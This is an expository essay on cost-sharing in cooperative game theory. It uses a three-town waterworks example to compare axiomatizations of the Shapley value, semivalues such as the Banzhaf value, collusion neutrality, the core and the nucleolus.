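*Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2024) proves that we can describe every cost function as a list of facilities, each with a fixed cost and a fixed set of users, even though most joint projects don't divide neatly into segments. A group pays the full cost of every facility that at least one of its members uses. Splitting each facility's cost equally among its users always gives the Shapley value.

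For the towns, the list has seven facilities. If A left, the others would stop paying only for the facility that A alone uses, so this one must cost 5.3 million, A's marginal cost. The rest follow in the same way, in millions of dollars:

| Users | Cost of the facility | Each user pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
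| B and C | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | −0.8 | −0.267 |

A pays 5.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.267 = 6.033 million, as before. The three private facilities cost 8.2 million, and the shared ones account for the 2.4 million that marginal-cost charges do not cover.

The last facility has a negative cost, a subsidy of 0.8 million dollars that any group collects once, whether it has one member or three. Dubey notes that an earlier version of the idea, with planes flying to several airports, allowed only positive costs and so covered only a limited class of cost functions. Allowing subsidies extends the idea to all cost functions.

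Dubey thinks the equal split hardly needs defending. If a facility costs the same whoever uses it, there is no reason to charge one user more than another, and people who don't use it shouldn't pay for it. Dubey asked high school students, actors, politicians and others who knew no game theory, and reports that they all gave this answer.

I find this persuasive for runways, but less so for the waterworks, because the towns' seven facilities don't exist. One has a cost of minus 0.8 million dollars, which would mean the towns are paid to build it. A uses nearly twelve times as much water as C, yet the two split their shared facility equally, and A's heavier use affects only the size of its private one. This step assumes that the value depends only on what each group would pay, not on how the costs arise. Dubey openly acknowledges this assumption, which Shapley stated as the first axiom of a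 1951 working paper. A town that thinks the real pipes should matter can reject the assumption, and then it has no reason to accept an equal split of imaginary facilities.

The representation can also be used to find a missing total. In one of Dubey's examples there are five users, a to e, but only three groups can form: a and b at a cost of 18, b, c and d at 22, and d and e at 16. Nobody has estimated the cost of serving all five. These figures are consistent with three facilities, one used by a and b that costs 6, one used by b, c and d that costs 12, and one used by d and e that costs 4. The total is therefore 22, and splitting each facility's cost equally among its users charges a to e 3, 7, 4, 6 and 2 respectively.

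### The step in the uniqueness proof that needs efficiency

Many rules are efficient, including the one that always uses the order A, B, C. Shapley proved that only one efficient rule also satisfies additivity, the null-user axiom and symmetry. Symmetry means that two users pay equal shares if they add the same cost to every group that contains neither of them.

The proof starts with the simplest games, called unanimity games. In a unanimity game, the value is 1 if all t members of a group T are present and 0 otherwise. Users outside T add nothing, so they get zero by the null-user axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same amount, a. These two axioms leave the size of a open. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1, so t × a = 1 and a = 1/t. If the value is d instead of 1, the same argument gives each member d/t.

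Additivity extends this to all other games, because every game is a sum of unanimity games with suitable payments. The towns' savings consist of 0.4 million that requires A and B, 0.4 million that requires B and C, and 0.8 million that requires all three. The shares are therefore

- A: 0.4/2 + 0.8/3 = 0.467 million
- B: 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 + 0.8/3 = 0.667 million
- C: 0.4/2 + 0.8/3 = 0.467 million

Subtracting these from the stand-alone costs again gives 6.033, 3.533 and 1.033 million. In general, one finds the payments by working up from single users to pairs and larger groups, assigning each group whatever the smaller groups within it don't account for. Some payments may be negative, but the argument still leaves only one possible rule. The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. It satisfies efficiency because the marginal costs in each ordering telescope to the total.

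Efficiency is easy to miss in statements of this theorem. Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* lists only symmetry, additivity and a version of the null-user axiom. The Banzhaf value also satisfies these three conditions, so the theorem is true in this form only if a "value function" is efficient by definition. If a is not fixed, many rules that average a user's contributions satisfy the other axioms, and *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) identifies these rules as the semivalues.

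The null-user axiom is as necessary as efficiency for singling out the Shapley value. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) keep efficiency, symmetry and a slightly stronger form of additivity, but replace the null-user axiom with a weaker condition. The rules that satisfy these conditions are all the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division, including those that put a negative weight on one of the two. A half-and-half mixture would charge the towns 4.78, 3.53 and 2.28 million, which is efficient but makes C pay more than the 1.5 million it would pay alone.

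*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that the axioms need to hold only for games obtained by adding and subtracting the game at hand and its subgames, which are the games that smaller groups of the same users would play. This partly answers another possible objection, that the towns have no reason to care how a rule divides unanimity games they will never play. The family of games is still large, but all of it comes from the towns' own figures.

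### Young's proof without additivity

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as fair. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper that led to a 1985 article, Young (1982) replaces it with strong monotonicity, which means that a user's share can fall only if at least one of the user's contributions falls. A user whose contributions are the same in two games must therefore get the same share in both. Young proves that only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency together.

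The null-user axiom now follows from the other axioms. In a game where every group is worth zero, symmetry makes all shares equal and efficiency makes them add up to zero, so every user gets zero. A null user in any other game makes the same zero contributions as a user in this one, and because a user's share depends only on its own contributions, the null user also gets zero.

The towns' savings illustrate the rest of the argument. We start with only the 0.8 million that requires all three towns. The towns are interchangeable, so efficiency gives each of them 0.267 million. Next, we add the 0.4 million that requires A and B. C's contributions don't change, so C still gets 0.267 million. The total is now 1.2 million, so efficiency leaves 0.933 million for A and B, or 0.467 million each. Finally, we add the 0.4 million that requires B and C. A's contributions don't change, so A keeps 0.467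 million. C is now in the same position as A and gets the same amount. B gets the remaining 0.667 million of the 1.6 million total.

The proof uses efficiency at every stage. By monotonicity, users unaffected by a change keep the same shares, and the exact total then determines what the others get. Young remarks that the proof takes "full advantage of efficiency and symmetry" to derive additivity instead of assuming it.

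### Myerson's balanced contributions

Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) uses neither additivity nor symmetry. It requires balanced contributions, which means that any two users affect each other's shares equally. This condition compares shares in groups of different sizes, so the shares are calculated starting with the smallest groups.

By efficiency, each town alone pays its stand-alone cost, and each pair pays its joint cost. Balanced contributions then splits a pair's saving equally, so A and B pay 6.3 and 4.0 million, B and C pay 4.0 and 1.3 million, and A and C pay 6.5 and 1.5 million. For all three towns together, the condition gives

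- A's share − 6.5 = B's share − 4.0
- C's share − 1.5 = B's share − 4.0

A must therefore pay 2.5 million more than B, and C must pay 2.5 million less than B. Infinitely many sets of charges have these differences, but efficiency requires the charges to add up to 10.6 million, so B must pay a third of the total, or 3.533 million. Without efficiency, we could add 1 million to every user's charge in every group, and contributions would remain balanced.

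Myerson's theorem also covers games in which users can't transfer what they are dividing, so there may be no total to match. Efficiency there means that no connected group misses an outcome that would make all of its members better off. If two rules satisfy balanced contributions and agree on all simpler cases, they differ by the same amount for everyone in a connected group. If that amount weren't zero, one rule would make every member better off than the other does, and the other would violate efficiency. The proof therefore uses a weak form of Pareto optimality, which is equivalent to an exact total when users are dividing money.

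### One function whose marginal contributions add up

The towns' marginal costs add up to only 8.2 million because they are calculated from the cost function itself. In *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, Hart and Mas-Colell look for another function, P, such that the users' marginal contributions to P add up to the amount to be divided in every game. They prove that only one function does this, which they call the potential, and that the users' marginal contributions to it are their Shapley values.

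For costs, we set P to zero when there are no users and apply the requirement to each group in turn. It gives

P(S) = [c(S) + sum of P(S without i) over the members i of S] / s

P for a single town is its stand-alone cost. P is (10.3 + 6.5 + 4.2)/2 = 10.5 million for A and B, 8.0 million for A and C, and 5.5 million for B and C. For all three towns, P is (10.6 + 10.5 + 8.0 + 5.5)/3 = 11.533 million. A's marginal contribution to P is therefore 11.533 − 5.5 = 6.033 million, B's is 11.533 − 8.0 = 3.533 million, and C's is 11.533 − 10.5 = 1.033 million.

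Hart and Mas-Colell assume only that each user's share is its marginal contribution to a single function, and that the shares add up exactly to the total cost in every game, including the games that smaller groups would play. They don't assume symmetry, additivity or the null-user axiom.

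## Values that give up the exact total

In every derivation of the Shapley value so far, the exact total has fixed the size of the shares. Without that requirement, the other conditions leave room for many rules, including charging everyone its marginal cost and charging everyone its stand-alone cost. Dubey and colleagues found all of them. They call a rule a semivalue if it meets four conditions, which for costs are as follows:

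- Linearity: adding two cost functions adds the charges, and doubling every cost doubles every charge.
- Symmetry: a user's charge depends on its role in the cost function and not on its name.
- Monotonicity: if adding users never lowers a group's cost, nobody's charge is negative.
- Projection: if every group costs exactly the sum of its members' stand-alone costs, each user pays its stand-alone cost.

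They proved that there is exactly one semivalue for each probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1.

### The chance that the others are already there

To see what the distribution does, take a single number t between 0 and 1. Suppose that when a user joins, each of the others is already present with chance t, independently of the rest. The user pays the cost it can expect to add. With n users, the chance that it finds a particular group of s others, and nobody else, is

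t^s × (1 − t)^(n − 1 − s)

Each fixed t gives one semivalue. To get the others, we draw t at random from some distribution and average the charges.

For the three towns, the calculation is short. A saves 0.4 million dollars if B is present, which has chance t, and another 0.8 million if B and C both are, which has chance t². A therefore pays 6.5 − 0.4t − 0.8t². In the same way, B pays 4.2 − 0.8t − 0.8t² and C pays 1.5 − 0.4t − 0.8t². In millions of dollars, this gives:

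| Chance t | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| 1/4 | 6.35 | 3.95 | 1.35 | 11.65 |
| 1/2 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 10.8 |
| 3/4 | 5.75 | 3.15 | 0.75 | 9.65 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| All values equally likely | 6.033 | 3.533 | 1.033 | 10.6 |

Stand-alone charges and marginal costs are the two extremes, and the last row is the Shapley value. Dubey and colleagues explain the connection by giving every user a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When a user arrives at time t, each other user has already arrived with probability t. Random arrival times also make every order of joining equally likely.

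It is less obvious why every semivalue must have this form. With only three towns, other rules also meet the four conditions. One charges each town the average of what it adds when exactly one other town is present, which gives 6.3, 3.8 and 1.3 million. This rule fails when village D, which adds nothing to any group's cost, joins the list of users. D's arrival shouldn't change the towns' bills, so A's charge must still be an average over cases in which exactly one of B and C is present. By symmetry, the same must hold for B and D, and for C and D. No case meets all three requirements, because among three users at least two are either both present or both absent.

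Dubey and colleagues require a rule to work for any number of users, which excludes all such cases. One of their two proofs uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. The theorem implies that if the order of the users doesn't matter and there is no limit on their number, their presence must behave like tosses of a single coin whose bias t was drawn at random.

### Why only the uniform distribution gives the exact total

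Take a game that pays 1 if all k members of a group T are present and nothing otherwise. A member adds 1 only if the other k − 1 are already there, so its share is the average of t^(k − 1). Together the members receive

k × average of t^(k − 1)

Efficiency requires this to equal 1 for every k. The average of t must therefore be 1/2, the average of t² must be 1/3, the average of t³ must be 1/4, and so on. These are the averages when all values of t from 0 to 1 are equally likely. No other distribution on that range has them, so the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

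The shares from a fixed t can still happen to add up to the total cost. With t at about 0.549, the towns would pay 6.04, 3.52 and 1.04 million, which add up to 10.6 million. But if C dropped out and A and B shared a plant, the two towns would together pay about 10.26 million at the same t for a plant that costs 10.3 million.

### The Banzhaf value

The best-known semivalue apart from Shapley's is the Banzhaf value, which sets t at 1/2. All groups of the other users are then equally likely, so the value is a plain average. For A, it is (6.5 + 6.1 + 6.5 + 5.3)/4 = 6.1 million. The American lawyer John Banzhaf introduced the idea in 1965 to measure voting power, and others later extended it to games in general.

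The Banzhaf value's total is correct when there are only two users, since each then finds the other present half the time. With more users, the total can be too high or too low. It collects too much from the towns but too little from the three taxi passengers, who would pay 1/2 each, or 1.5 in all, for taxis that cost 2.

A wrong total matters much less in voting, where nobody has a bill to pay. Suppose three people vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no. Under majority rule, a voter decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. If a proposal needs all three votes, a voter decides the outcome only when the other two both vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. The Banzhaf value is this probability, so it is 1/2 for each voter under majority rule and 1/4 when all three votes are needed. The Shapley value, which political scientists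 call the Shapley–Shubik index in voting, is 1/3 for each voter under both rules.

In *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, Einy and Haimanko argue that fixing total power at 1 is harmless when comparing voters within one committee but may invalidate comparisons between committees.

### Keeping the total and giving up symmetry

We can instead keep the exact total and let a rule favor some users over others. Weber, one of Dubey's two coauthors, showed in 1988 that efficiency, linearity, monotonicity and the null-user condition together imply a random-order value, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports. Such a rule differs from the Shapley value only in that the orders in which users join may have unequal probabilities, so the total stays exact.

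The weighted Shapley value gives each user a weight and builds a random order of users from last to first. It fills each position by choosing among the remaining users with probabilities proportional to their weights. Whichever member of a group joins last gets the saving that requires the whole group, so on average the members divide that saving in proportion to their weights.

If the towns are weighted by their populations of 100,000, 40,000 and 10,000, A gets 10/14 of the 0.4 million it saves with B, and 10/15 of the 0.8 million that can be saved only when all three join. A then pays about 5.68 million, B 3.55 million and C 1.37 million. Dividing the whole cost in proportion to population overcharged A, but when only the savings are divided this way, every town pays less than it would alone and larger towns still gain more.

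### What happens when two users merge

Outside voting, the main attraction of the Banzhaf value is how it treats mergers. Suppose A and B merge into a single water authority that takes part in the project as one user. Acting alone, the authority would pay $10.3 million and C would pay $1.5 million, while the joint works would still cost $10.6 million. The table gives each pair's combined bill, in millions of dollars, before and after a merger.

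| Pair | Banzhaf, separate | Shapley, separate | Either rule, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.7 | 9.567 | 9.7 |
| A and C | 7.2 | 7.067 | 7.2 |
| B and C | 4.7 | 4.567 | 4.7 |

A pair pays the same under the Banzhaf value whether or not it merges. Under the Shapley value, any pair pays about 133,000 dollars more if it merges, so an authority that already ran two of the towns could save that much by registering them as separate users. With other cost functions, merging can save a pair money. Two of the taxi passengers have Shapley shares of 2/3 each, or 4/3 together, but they would pay only 1 if they counted as a single party.

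The Banzhaf value is neutral because it sets t at exactly 1/2. Let S be any group of the users other than i and j. Half the time i joins S without j, and adds c(S and i) − c(S). The other half, j is already there, and i adds c(S, i and j) − c(S and j). The same holds for j with the names exchanged. When we add the two users' charges, c(S and i) and c(S and j) cancel, which leaves

c(S, i and j) − c(S)

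This is what the merged user would add to S. With any other fixed t, the two middle terms have unequal weights and don't cancel.

The outsider's bill can still change. When A and B merge, C's Banzhaf charge falls from 1.1 to 0.9 million, and the total falls from 10.8 to the correct 10.6 million. An efficient rule fixes the total, so with three users, if the merging pair pays the same as before, the third must too.

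Correcting the Banzhaf value to match the total cost removes its neutrality. If the planner scales the three towns' charges down to a total of 10.6 million, A and B together pay 9.52 million as separate users but would pay 9.7 million as a single authority, because the two-user charges need no scaling.

Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proves that only the Banzhaf value satisfies both neutrality to mergers and the dummy axiom, which requires a user that adds the same amount to every group to pay exactly that amount. Earlier proofs, including one by Casajus, had also assumed symmetry, meaning that interchangeable users are treated alike, or something close to it. Neutrality to mergers already implies symmetry. Ehud Lehrer introduced neutrality to mergers in 1988 under the name "2-efficiency". As Besner remarks, the Shapley value must violate this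 condition. It agrees with the Banzhaf value for two users, and neutrality allows only one way to extend those shares to larger groups.

### An impossibility for efficient rules

Users can also collude without merging. Two towns might remain separate but agree that neither will join any project without the other. A group that contains only one of them then gains nothing from that town's presence. A rule is collusion neutral if such an agreement never changes what the two receive together.

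*Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no rule combines efficiency, the null-user condition and collusion neutrality. The result holds only for three or more users, because with two, efficiency already fixes their combined share.

For the three-user proof, suppose a rule meets all three conditions. The full game is worth 1 when A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise. We start from a smaller game, which is worth 1 whenever A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. C is a null user in the smaller game and gets nothing, so A and B share the 1.

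1. Let B and C collude in the smaller game. B now takes part only if C does, so the game pays 1 only when all three are present, and it has become the full game. By neutrality, B and C together still receive what B alone received before. By efficiency, A's share is also unchanged.
2. Go back to the smaller game and let A and C collude instead. This too produces the full game. By neutrality, A and C together receive what A alone received in the smaller game.
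3. A's own share in the full game is also what it received in the smaller game, by step 1. C's share in the full game is therefore zero.
4. The same argument, starting from a game that only B and C need to join, gives A zero in the full game. Starting from A and C gives B zero. The three shares add up to 0, but efficiency requires them to add up to 1.

The argument holds even if the rule treats the users differently. It also covers larger groups, because any additional users can be null users who receive nothing throughout.

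Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, obtain a similar result for the opposite kind of agreement, in which either colluder can bring in the other. A group that contains one of them can then use both. If three users are all free to collude, neutrality would make their shares in the full game add up to only 3/4. The Banzhaf value gives the same total, with 1/4 for each user.

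### Ways around the impossibility

One option is to give up the null-user condition. Equal division is efficient and collusion neutral, because an agreement between two users changes neither the total nor the number of shares. According to *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009), it is the only such rule that is also symmetric. If we require linearity instead of symmetry, the remaining rules divide the total by weights fixed in advance, such as the towns' populations. These rules are immune to collusion because they ignore the costs of serving smaller groups, which collusion would distort, but for the same reason they would also charge village D.

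Limiting who can collude works better. Suppose the towns lie along one pipeline, with B in the middle, and only neighbors can cooperate or make agreements. Since A and C save nothing as a pair anyway, the restriction on cooperation leaves the cost figures unchanged. We pick one town as the root and work toward it from the far ends of the line, charging each town what it adds to the cost of those beyond it. The economist Gabrielle Demange proposed these "hierarchical outcomes" in 2004. In millions of dollars, they are:

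| Root | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| C | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Average | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Every row adds up to 10.6 million. In *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, van den Brink (2009) shows that if the network contains no loops, all these rules, including the average, are efficient and neutral to collusion between neighbors, and give nothing to users who add nothing within the network.

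Under the average, A and B pay 9.5 million together whether or not they collude. But if A and C could secretly agree to join only as a pair, their combined bill would fall from 7.2 to about 6.93 million, at B's expense. The case for the solution therefore depends on the assumption that distant towns can't make a deal. This seems natural for a chain of command, but much less so for three towns whose mayors can easily talk to each other.

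### Replacing efficiency with another axiom

Some theorists have tried to single out the Shapley value without assuming an exact total. Einy and Haimanko use a "gain-loss" axiom for voting games, which requires that if one voter has more power in one game than in another, some other voter has less. The axiom doesn't specify which voter loses power, or how much.

Under this weak condition, if the members of a committee are all alike, their power doesn't depend on how many votes a proposal needs to pass. For example, a committee of five might require three votes or all five. By symmetry, the members have equal power in each case. If they had more power in one case than in the other, everyone would gain and nobody would lose by switching to it, which the condition forbids. Among rules that satisfy the null-user condition, symmetry and a version of additivity for voting games, only multiples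 of the Shapley–Shubik index also meet this condition. The dummy axiom then sets the multiple to 1, because it gives a dictator a power of exactly 1.

For general games, Casajus (2012), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, gives a short proof of how the exact total follows from the axioms. The gain-loss axiom here applies only to pairs of games with the same total. One such game consists of the 0.8 million dollars that the towns save only if all three cooperate. In a second game, each town saves 0.267 million by itself, whatever the others do, so the total is also 0.8 million. The dummy axiom gives each town its own 0.267 million in the second game. In the first, the towns are interchangeable and must receive equal amounts. If these were larger than 0.267 million, every town would gain from the change to the first game, and if they were smaller, every town would lose.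 The gain-loss axiom rules out both, so each town must receive exactly 0.267 million. Additivity extends the result to all other games.

So the dummy axiom makes the shares add up to the total when users don't affect one another, and the gain-loss axiom extends this to games where they do. Neither axiom is enough alone. Half the Shapley value satisfies the gain-loss axiom but not the dummy axiom. The Banzhaf value satisfies the dummy axiom but gives each town only 0.2 million of the 0.8 million, so all three would lose at once, which the gain-loss axiom rules out. For dividing money, using these axioms hardly avoids the efficiency requirement, since one has to know the total before applying the gain-loss axiom. Einy and Haimanko themselves write that the condition on the total significantly limits the axiom's appeal for general games.

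In voting games the total is always 1, so the axiom needs no such condition, and the disagreement is about what power is. Einy and Haimanko think of power as something people compete for, so when one person gains it, someone else must lose it. Anyone who thinks every voter has less influence under a unanimity rule than under majority rule will reject the axiom, because it rules that out.

Other substitutes for efficiency restore a fixed total more directly. Einy and Haimanko describe one from 1977 by the economist Alvin Roth, who treated the value of a game as its worth to someone about to play it. Roth assumed that a player would be indifferent between two prospects: being one of k voters who must all agree, and having one chance in k of being a dictator. This assumption sets each voter's share at 1/k. Laruelle and Valenciano proposed in 2001 that when a smallest possible winning group loses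 its power to win, its members' total loss must equal everyone else's total gain. Einy and Haimanko point out that this makes total power the same in every voting game, which is efficiency except that the size of the total is left open.

Casajus also shows that one can drop additivity as well as efficiency by requiring that, if the difference between what two users add to each group is the same in two games, the difference between their shares must be the same too. Together with the dummy and gain-loss axioms, this condition again leaves only the Shapley value. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, instead keeps efficiency and weakens the voting version of additivity, requiring it only where no voter has a veto. Abe also requires that power be the same whether one counts the groups that can pass a proposal or those that can block it. Efficiency is still necessary there,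 since half the Shapley–Shubik index meets all the other conditions.

### Scores for training data

Machine-learning researchers use the same formulas to score training data. The "users" are examples or datasets, and the worth of a group is the performance of a model trained on it. A developer who only wants to find the least useful examples needs a ranking, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. Some researchers therefore drop efficiency and use the Banzhaf value or another semivalue. But different semivalues can rank the same examples differently, so choosing one over the Shapley value requires a further reason, such as a ranking that varies less when training is repeated. Lee and colleagues keep efficiency and drop symmetry, because some data derive from other data. Suppose an image and an exact copy of it raise a model's accuracy by 2 points,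 whether the training set contains one or both. The Shapley value credits each with 1 point. If the original must always join first, it gets 2 points and the copy gets none. Their method also allows a larger weight for less trusted data, which tends to place those data later in the order, where they get credit only for what they add to the rest. Lee and colleagues suggest varying one contributor's weight to see how much its score depends on that choice.

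## When an exact division leaves some group worse off

Rules whose shares add up to the total cost can still produce divisions that some users would refuse. An equal split, for example, charges town C more than twice what it would pay alone. A group of towns can also be charged more than it would pay on its own. If A pays 6.5 million dollars, B 4.0 million and C 0.1 million, no town pays more than it would alone, but A and B together pay 10.5 million and could build a shared plant for 10.3 million.

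The core is the set of divisions that give no group this reason to leave. A division is in the core if

- the shares of all users add up to c(N), and
- for every group S, the shares of its members add up to no more than c(S).

Young (1985) recounts in *Cost Allocation* that the founders of game theory mentioned the idea only in passing in 1944, and that Gillies and Shapley developed it in the 1950s. Ransmeier had anticipated it in his 1942 principle for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

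Towns A and B may together pay at most 10.3 million, so C must pay at least 0.3 million. Likewise, A must pay at least 5.3 million and B at least 2.6 million. The core therefore contains every division of the 10.6 million in which each town pays between its marginal cost and its stand-alone cost. The Shapley value and the blend of marginal and stand-alone costs are both in the core. Dividing by population is not, because it charges A 7.07 million, which is more than A's stand-alone cost.

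### No more than alone, no less than the cost added

Another common test of a division is whether every group pays at least what it adds to the cost. A group S adds c(N) minus the cost of serving everyone else. If it pays less than that, the other users subsidize it. Young and colleagues see the stand-alone test as a matter of incentives, since a division that passes it gives no group a reason to withdraw. They see the added-cost test as a matter of fairness, which applies even when the law forces the users to cooperate.

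When the shares add up to the total cost, the two tests are equivalent. Let T be all the users outside S. Together the two groups pay c(N), so

payment by S = c(N) − payment by T

S therefore pays at most c(S) exactly when T pays at least c(N) − c(S), which is what T adds to the cost of serving S. Every group is the complement of some other group, so all groups pass the stand-alone test if and only if all groups pass the added-cost test.

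The proof fails if the shares don't add up to the total cost. If each town pays its marginal cost, A and B together pay 7.9 million, less than the 10.3 million their own plant would cost, and no other group overpays either. But serving C alone costs 1.5 million and serving all three towns costs 10.6 million, so A and B add 9.1 million, 1.2 million more than they pay. If each town instead pays its stand-alone cost, every group covers the cost it adds, but A and B together pay 10.7 million, 0.4 million more than their own plant would cost.

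Young points out that the core matters for regulated monopolies too, because a competitor can win over a group of customers that pays more than it would cost to serve separately. Suppose a single company serves all three towns and collects 6.5 million from A, 4.0 million from B and 0.1 million from C. A rival could offer to supply A and B for 10.4 million instead of 10.5 million and still make a profit. The company would be left with C, which pays 0.1 million and costs 1.5 million to serve.

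### When no exact division is stable

Sometimes every exact division overcharges some group. Take three users who would each pay 6 alone, while any pair would pay 7 and all three would pay 12. (Young's version of this example has a total of 11.) Acting together is still the cheapest plan, because a pair and a single user would pay 13 between them. In a core allocation, each pair would have to satisfy

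- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7
- x₁ + x₃ ≤ 7
- x₂ + x₃ ≤ 7

Each user appears in two of these conditions, so adding the conditions together shows that twice the total payment is at most 21. The users can therefore pay at most 10.5 in total without some pair objecting, but the bill is 12, so the core is empty.

Any pair that leaves can be split by an offer from the third user. If users 1 and 2 leave and pay 3.5 each, user 3 has to pay 6 and can offer user 1 a better deal, in which user 1 pays 3.4 and user 3 pays 3.6. User 2 is then alone and has the same reason to make an offer. While they bargain, the three users pay a total of 13 for something they could have for 12.

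The taxi passengers are in this position. Any pair can share a taxi for 1, so if the three pay more than 1.5 of their total cost of 2, some pair would pay less by travelling without the third.

When users are identical, the core is nonempty if and only if no smaller group has a lower cost per head than the full group. Here the cost per head is 4 for the full group and 3.5 for a pair, so the core is empty. Young and colleagues give an example with seven identical users who save 63 by cooperating, while any five of them would save 48. No matter how the seven divide the 63, some five of them get 45 or less in total, which is less than they would save on their own. The total saving still grows with every user who joins, so economies of scale don't guarantee a nonempty core.

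The core of the three towns is also empty if the joint works cost 12.0 million dollars, but simply because two separate plants would then be cheaper.

### Subsidies, partial recovery and exit fees

Outside money can remedy an empty core. If a government pays 1.5 of the bill of 12, the three users can pay 3.5 each, and no pair can do better on its own. Game theorists call the smallest contribution that achieves this the cost of stability. The users' shares must still add up to the remaining 10.5.

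The subsidy of 1.5 is larger than the cost it avoids, because keeping the three together saves only 1 compared with a pair and a single user. It isn't wasteful, though, because the users pay 10.5 instead of 13 and gain 2.5, while taxpayers lose 1.5, for a net gain of 1. But taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay more than the whole benefit of cooperation. The government would also have to offer the money only if all three stay, because a pair that could keep its share of the subsidy after leaving would still leave.

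A supplier could instead charge the same amounts as with a subsidy but bear the loss itself, recovering only 10.5 of the 12, or 87.5%. The taxi firm could recover 75%. Stating the shortfall as a fraction makes it easier to set a general rule, because the same minimum recovery percentage can apply to large and small projects.

The third remedy keeps the exact total but charges an exit fee to any group that leaves. If each user pays 4, every pair pays 1 more than it would on its own, so a fee of 1 is enough to stop pairs from gaining by leaving. No division works with a smaller fee. With a fee of e, each pair would accept a bill of up to 7 + e. Because each user belongs to two pairs, adding up the three conditions gives 24 ≤ 21 + 3e, so e must be at least 1. The divisions that need only the smallest possible fee form the least core, which here contains just the equal split.

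If the fee works, nobody pays it and it costs taxpayers nothing, but somebody must have the authority to impose it. Where nobody does, the size of the fee needed still helps in judging whether a division will hold, because breaking away usually involves some trouble and expense. A division that overcharges a pair by 1 may hold if negotiating a separate deal would cost the pair more than 1.

### The nucleolus

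The same calculation works when the core isn't empty, except that the fee becomes negative. The least core then contains the divisions that make the smallest gain any group gets from cooperating as large as possible. For the towns, the only such division charges them 5.967, 3.667 and 0.967 million. Each town saves 0.533 million compared with building alone, and each pair saves more than that compared with its own best plan.

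The least core often contains many divisions. If village D, which adds nothing to any group's cost, joins the towns, every core allocation charges it zero. D then gains zero and no group gains less, so every core allocation is in the least core. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, chooses among these divisions by making the smallest gain as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on until one division remains. With D present, it again charges the towns 5.967, 3.667 and 0.967 million. The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is nonempty.

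Young thinks the best argument for the nucleolus is its consistency. Suppose C has agreed to pay 0.967 million, leaving A and B to divide the remaining 9.633 million. A won't pay more than the 6.5 million it would pay alone, and B won't pay more than 4.2 million. Either could also cooperate with C at C's agreed charge, but this would cost them more. A's share must therefore lie between 5.433 and 6.5 million, and the nucleolus charges A the midpoint, 5.967 million. The same holds for any other pair of towns, so no two would want to renegotiate how they divide the cost between themselves.

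Sobolev proved in 1975 that the nucleolus is the only efficient rule that treats interchangeable users alike, has a general form of this property, and is unaffected by changes of currency or by costs that a single user bears under every plan. Young finds the result most persuasive when the core is nonempty, because otherwise the definition of the smaller problem facing the remaining users becomes inconsistent.

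The nucleolus compares groups by their total gain, so a gain of 1 million counts the same for two users as for ten. Young and colleagues consider two other measures. The per capita nucleolus, which they call the "weak nucleolus", divides each group's gain by its number of members. The proportional nucleolus compares what a group saves in the joint project with what it could save separately. The three rules give quite different bills, in millions of dollars:

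| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 5.97 | 3.67 | 0.97 |
| Per capita nucleolus | 6.10 | 3.40 | 1.10 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.50 |

The proportional nucleolus gives B the whole saving of 1.6 million, because no group can save anything without B. This allocation is still in the core, but A and C would gain nothing by taking part, so their mayors seem to have little reason to join.

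### Submodular costs and the Shapley value

The Shapley value is defined without reference to groups that might leave, so it may fall outside the core. Shapley proved in 1971 that it is always in the core if costs are submodular. Lim (2026) outlines the argument in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*.

If users join one at a time and each pays what it adds to the cost, then with submodular costs no group S pays more than c(S). If only the members of S joined, in the same order, their payments would total exactly c(S). When everyone joins, each member of S arrives after the same members of S as before, and possibly after other users too. By submodularity it adds no more than it would have without them, so the group pays at most c(S). This holds for every order, so it also holds when payments are averaged over the orders.

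In the order A, B, C, for example, B and C add 3.8 and 0.3 million to the cost, or 4.1 million together. Without A, they would add 4.2 and 1.1 million, or 5.3 million together, which is the cost of their own plant.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's costs had this property too. Young reproduces the figures in millions of dollars. A system for one purpose costs 163.5 for navigation, 140.8 for flood control and 250.1 for power. A system for two costs 301.6 for navigation and flood control, 378.8 for navigation and power, and 367.4 for flood control and power. A system for all three costs 412.6. The Shapley value assigns 117.8 million to navigation, 100.8 million to flood control and 194.0 million to power, so no purpose or pair is charged more than its own separate system would cost.

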